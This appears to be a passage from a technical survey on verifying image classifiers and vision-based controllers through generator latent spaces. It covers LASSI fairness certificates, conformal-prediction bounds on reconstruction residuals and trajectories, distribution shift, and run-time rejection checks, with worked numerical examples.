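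The flow is Glow. The researchers compute a direction a by subtracting the average code of portraits without the attribute from the average code of portraits with it. The people similar to a given person x are those whose codes lie on the segment E(x) + α·a, with α between −1 and 1. The deployed classifier consists of the encoder E, a network R that turns the code into a representation of 512 numbers, and a linear classifier C. The proof has three steps:

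1. Smooth R by running it on many codes with random values of α and taking the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. A theorem then gives a distance d1 such that the smoothed representation of every code on the segment lies within d1 of the representation of x.
2. Apply randomized smoothing to C, which gives a radius d2 around the representation within which its answer cannot change.
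3. Certify the image if d1 is smaller than d2.

With the chosen settings, each certificate holds with a probability of at least 98.9%. It applies to the smoothed system as deployed, which takes the photograph itself as input because it contains no decoder. Glow's inverse matters only for the similar people, whose pictures are defined by the decoder G. The proof covers those pictures because encoding G(z) gives back z. With a VAE, encoding a picture decoded from the segment could give a code off the segment, which the proof would not cover.

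The table shows the share of test portraits with a certificate for smile detection. "Extra images" means ordinary training with additional pictures generated along the segment. The first three result columns are for portraits of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Attribute varied | Ordinary training | Extra images | LASSI | LASSI, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6% | 12.2% | 98.0% | 70.6% |
| Young | 38.2% | 43.0% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
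| Blond hair | 3.4% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| All three together | 0.0% | 3.6% | 86.5% | 72.7% |

With ordinary training, the model gave the same answer for the original portrait and both ends of the pale-skin segment in 78% of cases, so its low figures don't mean that it was almost always unfair. LASSI trains R to map the whole segment to nearly the same representation, which makes the answer stable and the stability provable.

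Accuracy with LASSI was about 86% on the smaller portraits, the same as with ordinary training on Glow's codes. An ordinary image classifier working directly on the photographs reached 90.9%, so the whole design lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. Certifying one image took up to 6 seconds.

This segment has no width either, and Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that the similar people in the proof may not include everyone a human would call similar, and that certificates may not always transfer to the real world. They tested the transfer on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-drawn objects, by drawing the same object at 15 orientations. LASSI certified 81.3% of 300 test images for changes of orientation. For 0.3% of the images, the classifier's answer differed between orientations, and LASSI certified none of the 15 views in those cases. This is the right test to run, but 0.3% of 300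 is a single image, so the result shows mainly that the classifier was almost always consistent. It is little evidence of how often false certificates would occur with a less consistent classifier.

### Certificates for classifiers of codes since LASSI

Newer work does part of what LASSI does. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also smooths a classifier with random noise in a generator's latent space, but the classifier works on generated images, so the certificate does not cover photographs. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) trains classifiers for certified individual fairness where the sensitive attribute is an ordinary input feature. Changing that feature requires no generator, but a photograph has no separate input for skin tone.

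In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained encoder and no generator. They model the codes of each class as a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and assign a new image to the class whose distribution best fits its code. They compute the certified radius around the code from a formula, without a verifier or random sampling.

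Suppose codes have one coordinate. Two equally common classes have means 0 and 2, both with a spread of 1, and each class's score is minus the squared distance to its mean. The code 0.4 scores −0.16 for the first class and −2.56 for the second, a margin of 2.4. When the spreads are equal, the radius is the margin divided by twice the distance between the means. Here it is 2.4/4 = 0.6, which equals the distance from the code to the boundary at 1.

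The radius holds even if the real codes do not follow normal distributions, because it depends only on the classifier's formula. The assumption affects how many images receive a useful radius, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that this share falls gradually as the codes depart from the assumed distributions. They report certified accuracy that matches or exceeds that of the best existing methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

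Dividing the latent radius by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image converts it into a guarantee about the photograph. If that constant is 10, a radius of 0.6 around the code becomes 0.06 around the photograph. The guarantee then covers every pixel change up to that length, which is enough for faint noise but far too little for a turn of the head.

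## Statistical bounds and run-time checks

Most methods for extending a latent-space proof to a photograph need a bound on the residual. No proof can set that bound for images a camera has not yet recorded, but an engineer can estimate it from real images. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a bound and caps the probability that a new image's residual exceeds it, whatever distribution the residuals follow.

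### A bound from held-out images

The engineer first freezes the generator G, the encoder E and the settings of any search. They then take n real images that played no part in training, compute the length of each residual and sort the lengths from smallest to largest. For a failure probability α, the bound q is the k-th smallest length, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, k is 990, so q is the 990th smallest length.

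The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If a new image comes from the same population as the 999 calibration images, then before anyone looks at the values, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It exceeds the 990th smallest calibration residual only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has probability 10/1,000.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. Its only premise is that the images are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a fixed population meet this premise, but consecutive frames from one drive generally do not.

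The rule needs at least 1/α − 1 images, which is 99 for α = 0.01. At that minimum, q is the largest residual. With fewer images, k exceeds n and there is no finite bound.

The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. For 999 independent images, the true rate at which the residuals of new images exceed q has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so an unlucky set could give a rate of 1.5%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% for the set actually collected should use the 995th smallest residual.

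### Combining the bound with a proof

Suppose a verifier has proved that the score f(G(z)) is at least m for every code z in the certified region Zc, and that f has Lipschitz constant L. For each calibration image, the engineer searches for the closest certified image, with codes clipped to Zc, and records the distance. If L·q is less than m, the margin condition holds whenever a new image is within q of a certified one. The joint claim is then:

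For a new image from the same population as the calibration images, f gives an allowed output with probability at least 1 − α.

The probability is over the draw of both the calibration images and the new one. The proof itself adds no failure probability.

In the two-pixel example, the margin condition requires residuals below 0.124, so q must also be below 0.124. If the 990th smallest distance is 0.1, the claim holds at 99%. The image (0.2, 0.3), which the network misclassifies, can still occur, but images that far from the certified set make up at most about 1% of the population.

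The claim limits the failure rate over all images, so the rate for one kind of image can be much higher. If 1% of the photographs show dusk and all of those have long residuals, the network may fail on every dusk photograph while the claim remains true. A similar problem arises when the system relies on the certificate only for images that pass some check. If 10% of images pass and all the failures are among them, a 1% failure rate overall becomes 10% among accepted images. The engineer can avoid this by calibrating only on images that pass the same check.

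The engineer may not need the proof. If the network is right on all 999 labelled images, the same counting argument, which needs no generator or Lipschitz constant, shows that the probability of this happening and the next image then failing is at most 1/1,000. The proof does cover codes that the calibration images rarely reach, such as those for extreme head angles, but this helps only if residuals are no larger there than elsewhere, which conformal prediction doesn't check.

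For photographs, the pixel bound will often be too large to use. Typical residuals on small portraits exceed the radii at which researchers test Lipschitz networks, and a 99% bound would be even larger. The engineer can instead calibrate a bound on the change in the network's score, |f(x) − f(G(ẑ))|, and compare it with m, which removes L from the calculation.

### Bounds over a whole run

A controller processes many images, and each one is another chance to exceed the bound. In the taxiing benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues describe, a run lasts 16 seconds, or 320 steps of 0.05 seconds. The simplest way to cover all the steps is a union bound, since the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. If a total failure probability of 0.01 is split equally, each step may fail with probability 0.01/320, or 1 in 32,000, so the rule needs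 at least 31,999 calibration images.

Images at step 200 come from different positions than images at step 1, so each step needs its own calibration set. One recorded run supplies one image per step, and bounding the error at every step takes 31,999 runs, or about 142 hours of taxiing. The benchmark's controller updates the steering once a second and holds it in between, so only 16 images per run affect the aircraft. Bounding the error on those takes 1,599 runs, or about 7 hours.

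Calibrating on whole runs requires much less data. The engineer keeps only the worst residual from each run and applies the order-statistic rule to these residuals. With probability at least 1 − α, the residual of every image in a new run is then at most q. For α = 0.01 this takes as few as 99 runs, or 26 minutes of taxiing, and frames within a run may depend on each other in any way. The runs must be exchangeable, and *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) relies on independent trajectories being exchangeable. Cutting one long recording into 99 pieces does not produce independent runs, because all the pieces show the same light and the same runway.

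The drawback is that the largest residual at any step sets the bound for every step. If the residual is large only near the edge of the runway, the proof still has to cover a residual of that size on the centreline. Geng, Waite and colleagues mention earlier work that gives different time steps different weights. Their method divides the state space into regions with separate bounds, because errors often depend more on where the system is than on the time. They tested it on a simulated car with a camera and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, and report significantly smaller reachable sets than with time-based weights.

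For a closed-loop system, the matching proof covers every starting state in a set and every image within some distance ρ of what the generator can produce at the current state. If q is at most ρ, a new run is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The engineer has to measure each residual at the recorded state, as Katz and colleagues did when measuring recall. The calibration runs have to use the controller that the proof covers, since a different controller would visit different states.

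### Intervals for an encoder's codes

Published studies have calibrated quantities other than the pixel residual. *Semantic uncertainty intervals for disentangled latent spaces* (Sankaranarayanan, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) bounds latent codes. The researchers trained an encoder for StyleGAN2 generators on images with reduced resolution or missing parts. For each coordinate that controls a recognisable attribute, such as a smile, the encoder returns a best guess, a lower limit and an upper limit. The limits may be too narrow, so the researchers multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by a common factor λ. They choose the smallest λ at which the intervals miss few enough true values on calibration images.

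Their guarantee differs from the conformal one. With their settings, the average share of coordinates outside their intervals is at most 10%, with at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration images. The simplest version of the rule adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the share measured on n images, where δ is the 10% chance of exceeding that limit. With the 5,000 images of one experiment, this adds about 0.015, so the measured share must be at most 8.5%. The researchers used a tighter formula.

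A guarantee on the average share of coordinates is too weak to decide whether a code lies in Zc. If a code has ten coordinates and the intervals miss one of them for every image, the guarantee holds even though no code lies entirely inside its intervals. An engineer could instead record, for each calibration image, the smallest λ at which every interval contains its true value, and apply the order-statistic rule to these values. The resulting box then misses any part of the code with probability at most α. If the box lies inside Zc, the engineer can treat the image as a member, with the same error rate.

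True codes exist only for generated images, and the main experiments used 100,000 of these images per model for training, calibration and validation. For real portraits, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues estimated the codes by inversion and added them to a calibration set that also contained generated images. Calibrating on a mixed set does not give the guarantee for real portraits alone. For example, if the allowed miss rate is 10% and half the set is real, calibration can succeed when the intervals never miss on generated images but miss 20% of the time on real portraits. The paper reports example pictures and interval widths for real portraits, with wider intervals at lower resolutions, but not how often the intervals contained the right codes.

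### Bounds on trajectories

*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the whole system drifts when generated images replace the simulator's. The three simulated tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill and swinging a pendulum. The generator turns the physical state into a 96 by 96 pixel image and has no other inputs. From each random start, the researchers ran the controller for 20 steps with the simulator's images and again with generated images. They calibrated a 95% bound on the largest gap between the two runs at any step, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in position, speed and the other state variables. They then widened the final set of reachable states by this bound.

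The table compares the bounds with those for a conditional GAN. Recall is the share of successful starting cells that the verifier confirms with the deterministic generator. A cell counts as successful if all 100 sampled starts reach the goal with the simulator's images.

| Task | Bound, conditional GAN | Bound, deterministic generator | Recall before widening | Recall after widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
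| Cart and pole | 1.472 | 0.093 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Hill | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Much of the loss comes from how narrow the goals are. The pole has to end within 12 degrees of vertical, and widening by the bound of 0.093 radians (5.3 degrees) uses up 44% of that allowance on each side. For the pendulum, the widening uses up a third. Part of the improvement in the bounds came from a training term that penalises differences between the controller's actions on real and generated images. Without it, the bound for the cart and pole was 0.111.

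The guarantee is narrower than the recall figures suggest. If the random starts came from the whole starting set, the 5% failure probability is an average over that set. For the cart and pole, the bound could fail on every run from 180 of the 3,600 cells and hold from all the others. The researchers also widened only the last set, so the implemented check supports a claim about reaching the goal but not about avoiding an obstacle on the way. The "real" system in the calibration was a simulator. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, which reports further work on these generators, limits its certificates to the surrogate system and leaves a statistical transfer to future work.

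Geng, Waite and colleagues need no model of the camera because they treat the perception network's output as the true position plus an error, which they bound with conformal prediction. Their proof covers the controller and the physics for every error within that bound. Some of the same researchers had earlier bounded the difference between two controllers' outputs.

### Guarantees over random starting states

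Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, apply statistics to where a run begins. They draw N starting states at random and run a verifier on each one, covering every latent code of the generator over K steps. If the verifier proves V of them safe, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

probability that a new start is safe ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

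With their N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is 0.030, so the bound cannot exceed 97% even if every sampled start passes. They tested the method in simulators for taxiing, lane following and drone flight, and on a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. For the physical car, they used 400 hand-labelled photographs to adapt a generator from simulation.

The theorem covers all images within ε of a generated one. It extends to real camera images under the assumption that, for every state and condition, some latent code gives an image within ε of the real one. To support this assumption, Ma and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the best latent code for each test image, with generators of 2 to 64 latents. The average error fell as the number of latents grew, but it cannot establish the assumption, which must hold for even the worst image under any condition.

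Trajectory-level calibration could replace the assumption. Let ε be the conformal bound on the worst residual of a run, with failure probability α, and let p be the probability that the verifier can prove a random start safe for all images within ε. A run is safe if its start passes verification and all its images stay within ε, so it is safe with probability at least p − α. For p = 0.97 and α = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.96. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) similarly combines a conformal bound on prediction errors over a whole trajectory with verified safety over sampled starts, but for systems with unknown dynamics. It uses a time-series method for the trajectory bound because this is more efficient than a union bound.

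### When the calibration images stop being representative

All these bounds assume that later images come from the same population as the calibration images, and new weather breaks this assumption. If the engineer calibrated on dry runways and 5% of later images show rain, the bound may fail on every rainy image. The failure probability can then reach 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 6%. More generally, it can rise by up to the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of images under the old and new populations.

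A new camera can cause a larger failure through a change too small to notice by eye. The best taxiing generator from Akinwande and colleagues had an error of 0.032 per pixel. If a replacement camera adds independent noise of 0.02 per pixel, the typical error rises to √(0.032² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.038. The bound calibrated on the old camera might be only 0.036, because residuals of similar images tend to have similar lengths, and most of the new images would exceed it.

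The 1% figure does not protect against an attacker, who looks specifically for failures instead of drawing images from a population. In the two-pixel example, the image (0.2, 0) scores 1.1, and raising the second pixel above 0.275 makes the score negative. If the calibrated bound is 0.3, an attacker can set that pixel to 0.28 and stay within the bound.

*Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) bounds the prediction error of a model that works on latent codes, and uses a union bound to extend the result over time. For physical systems, it suggests fitting a surrogate model to recorded data and sampling errors from simulated runs. Its theorem then assumes that these errors are exchangeable with a future real-world error, but a flaw in the surrogate would undermine that assumption.

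Calibrating separately for each kind of weather helps only with conditions that have been recorded, and only if the system can tell which one applies.

### Rejecting images at run time

A system can compute the residual of each new image and refuse to rely on the certificate if the residual exceeds a threshold or the code lies outside Zc. A refusal has to trigger some fallback, such as braking or alerting a driver.

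The conformal bound q is a natural threshold, because the system then rejects at most 1% of familiar images. In the emergency-braking benchmark, the controller runs 20 times a second, so a 1% rate would mean a false alarm every five seconds on average. Reducing this to one an hour requires α = 1/72,000 and at least 71,999 calibration images. Calibrating on whole runs instead limits the share of runs with an alarm. With 16-second runs and α = 0.01, about one run in every 27 minutes of driving would have an alarm. However, calibrating this way raises the threshold, so the system accepts more images that it should reject.

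Neither calibration limits the number of accepted failures, because the calibration set contains only familiar images. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the check rejects 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones. Of 100,000 images, it correctly rejects 95, wrongly rejects 999 and accepts 5 unfamiliar ones. An operator who sees that about nine in ten rejections are wrong may start to ignore them.

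A threshold of m/L, taken from the margin condition, guarantees the certified answer on every accepted image, regardless of weather or attacker. With the portrait autoencoders and Lipschitz networks discussed earlier, however, the system would reject nearly every image.

Reconstruction-based checks also accept some images that are nothing like the training data. For example, an autoencoder used to find faulty products can learn to nearly copy its input if its code is long enough, and then it reproduces the faults too. Normalizing flows and searches over StyleGAN's extended latent space have the same weakness. A shorter code makes unfamiliar images harder to reproduce, but it also increases the residuals of familiar ones.

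Low-contrast images can also pass the check. Suppose the threshold is 0.04 per pixel and thick fog turns the scene into a grey frame whose pixels vary by about 0.03 around their mean. If the decoder can produce a plain grey image, the residual is about 0.03 and the system accepts the frame, even though the reconstruction shows no obstacles or lane markings. Dividing the residual by the photograph's contrast would catch this case but would also cause more false alarms on harmless low-contrast scenes.

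Checking whether an image's code lies in the certified region catches some unfamiliar images with small residuals. In the two-pixel example, an unfamiliar image at (0.9, 0) has no residual, but its code of 0.9 lies outside a certified region of [−0.3, 0.3]. An unfamiliar image at (0.25, 0) passes both checks. The code check can also reject many images when the certified region is small. About a quarter of the altered CIFAR-10 photographs that Wong and Kolter studied had codes within a radius of 2.7, so a system with a certificate for that radius would reject roughly three out of four.

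Encoder error near the edge of the region needs a separate allowance. To set it, the engineer can run a slow search for the best code of each calibration image, record the distance from that code to the encoder's code, and take the conformal bound c on those distances. The system then accepts a code only if it lies inside Zc and at least c from its boundary. For example, the encoder gives the image (0.31, 0) the code 0.29. With c = 0.02, the system accepts only codes in [−0.28, 0.28], so it correctly rejects the image. The bound can be wrong if the slow search misses the best code.

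Geng, Zhou and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both do their statistics before deployment, and neither study tests a rejection rule, so their results don't show what share of failures such a rule would accept. An engineer has to measure that share on images the network gets wrong, separately for each kind of failure. If the rule rejects all of 300 independent failures in fog, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 1% of failures in that kind of fog, but the test gives no rate for snow.
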